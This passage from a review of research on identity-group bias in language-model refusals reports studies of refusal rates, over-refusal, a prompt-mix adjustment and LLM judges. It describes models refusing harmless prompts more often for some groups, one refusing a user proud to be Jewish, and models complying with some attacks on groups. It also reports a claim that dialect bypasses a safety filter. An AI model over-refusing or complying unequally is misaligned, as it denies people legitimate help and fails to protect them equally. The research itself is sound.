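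GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all refused more often when the target was Jews or Muslims than when it was Christians, atheists or Taoists. Requests about Mexicans were refused more often than requests about Americans, Canadians or French people. Gemini and Llama also refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

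Every request is harmful, so each answer that complies is a missed attack. The models therefore fail both counterfactual invariance and equality of false negatives, missing more attacks on majority groups and on women. Wang and Song's hate speech detectors also missed attacks on women more often. Someone who thinks the same insult does more harm to a persecuted group might defend some of the difference, but Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how severe each request was for each group.

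Measuring false positives requires harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on four benchmarks with both harmful and harmless prompts. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about identity groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts. An older model in the same family, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a person who said they were proud to be Jewish.

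These rates depend heavily on the prompts. On BOLD, which uses sentence openings from Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts.

Groups also differ in how many of their prompts are toxic, which distorts a comparison of overall refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones for every group. If 30% of the prompts about group A are toxic and 10% of those about group B, it refuses 22% of the first and 14% of the second, although it treats the groups identically. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix:

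adjusted rate = P(refusal | group, toxic) × P(toxic) + P(refusal | group, harmless) × P(harmless)

If 20% of prompts overall are toxic, the adjusted rate is 18% for both groups. In the real data, the mix of prompts accounted for up to 1.2 percentage points of a group's refusal rate in Llama-3-8B and 2.2 points in the European model Teuken.

Their results on harmful prompts need more caution. They conclude that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups. The worst case is Airavata, an Indian model, which complied with 9.0% of attacks on people with mental disabilities. But the two language models that judged the answers often disagreed about what counted as harmful. One put Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate of harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. That model's rates for different groups ranged from 0.04% for Muslims to 0.20% for women, a much smaller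 gap than the one between the judges. The judges agreed closely on refusals of harmless prompts.

Across the 21 models, the rates of refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On a benchmark of borderline requests, Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.8% and 0.2%), while Airavata had high rates of both (40.7% and 11.7%). For a single scorer, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The differences between models show how much room there is to reduce both errors by distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones more accurately.

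### Refusals and who is asking

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether two models respond differently depending on the user's identity group. The models were asked to complete 2,219 sentence openings from BOLD. Some requests began with a short biography ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and others had no biography but used African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. When the biography stated the user's race, Google's Gemma-3-12B refused Black users 7.5 percentage points more often than white users. It almost never refused when dialect was the only signal. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused in either case.

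Haq and Saldías interpret this as a safety filter that reacts to stated identity and that dialect can bypass. Their breakdown of the refusals suggests a simpler explanation for much of the result. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals declined on policy grounds. The other 98% were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a natural reaction to half a sentence. There were 630 evasions when the biography gave the user's race as Black, 116 when the prompt was in African American English, and 95 when it was in standard English with no biography. Removing the biography was therefore enough to eliminate most evasions, even without dialect.

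The difference between Black and white biographies remains, because those prompts differ in a single word. It shows that Gemma is less helpful to users who say they are Black, but it is not good evidence of a safety penalty. The dialect condition also used only one rewritten instruction, followed by the start of a sentence in standard English, so it is weak evidence about people who write whole messages in the dialect.

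### Why a refusal gap does not identify its cause

A refusal can have several causes. Internet text shapes the model before any safety training. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to copy example refusals, which may mention some groups more than others. Reward training follows, and a company may add a filter that blocks prompts or answers. Khorramrouz and Levy tested Gemini with its adjustable filter off and at a lenient setting and found little difference, which makes that filter an unlikely cause of most refusals. They did not investigate the other possible causes. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect gaps in the safety training data, but note that a model's behaviour alone cannot confirm this.

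In the previous section's example, a biased harm score raised refusals from 5% to 16% for questions about group A and to 7% for questions about group B. An auditor could find the same rates in a model that had learned them from example refusals and then trained on a fair reward.

An auditor who has the reference model can calculate β × log(π/π_ref) for each response. If training has reached its optimum under the exponential form, this equals the reward plus a constant for each prompt. The auditor can then tell which responses to a prompt the reward favoured, but not whether the scores were calibrated or had equal averages across groups, because the constants are unknown.

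Demir and colleagues could link the growing gaps to reward training because they tested the policy before and after that training and measured the reward model's bias separately. To trace a refusal gap to a safety reward model in the same way, a developer would train two policies from the same reference model, with the same prompts and settings and only the safety scores changed, and compare how often each policy refuses.
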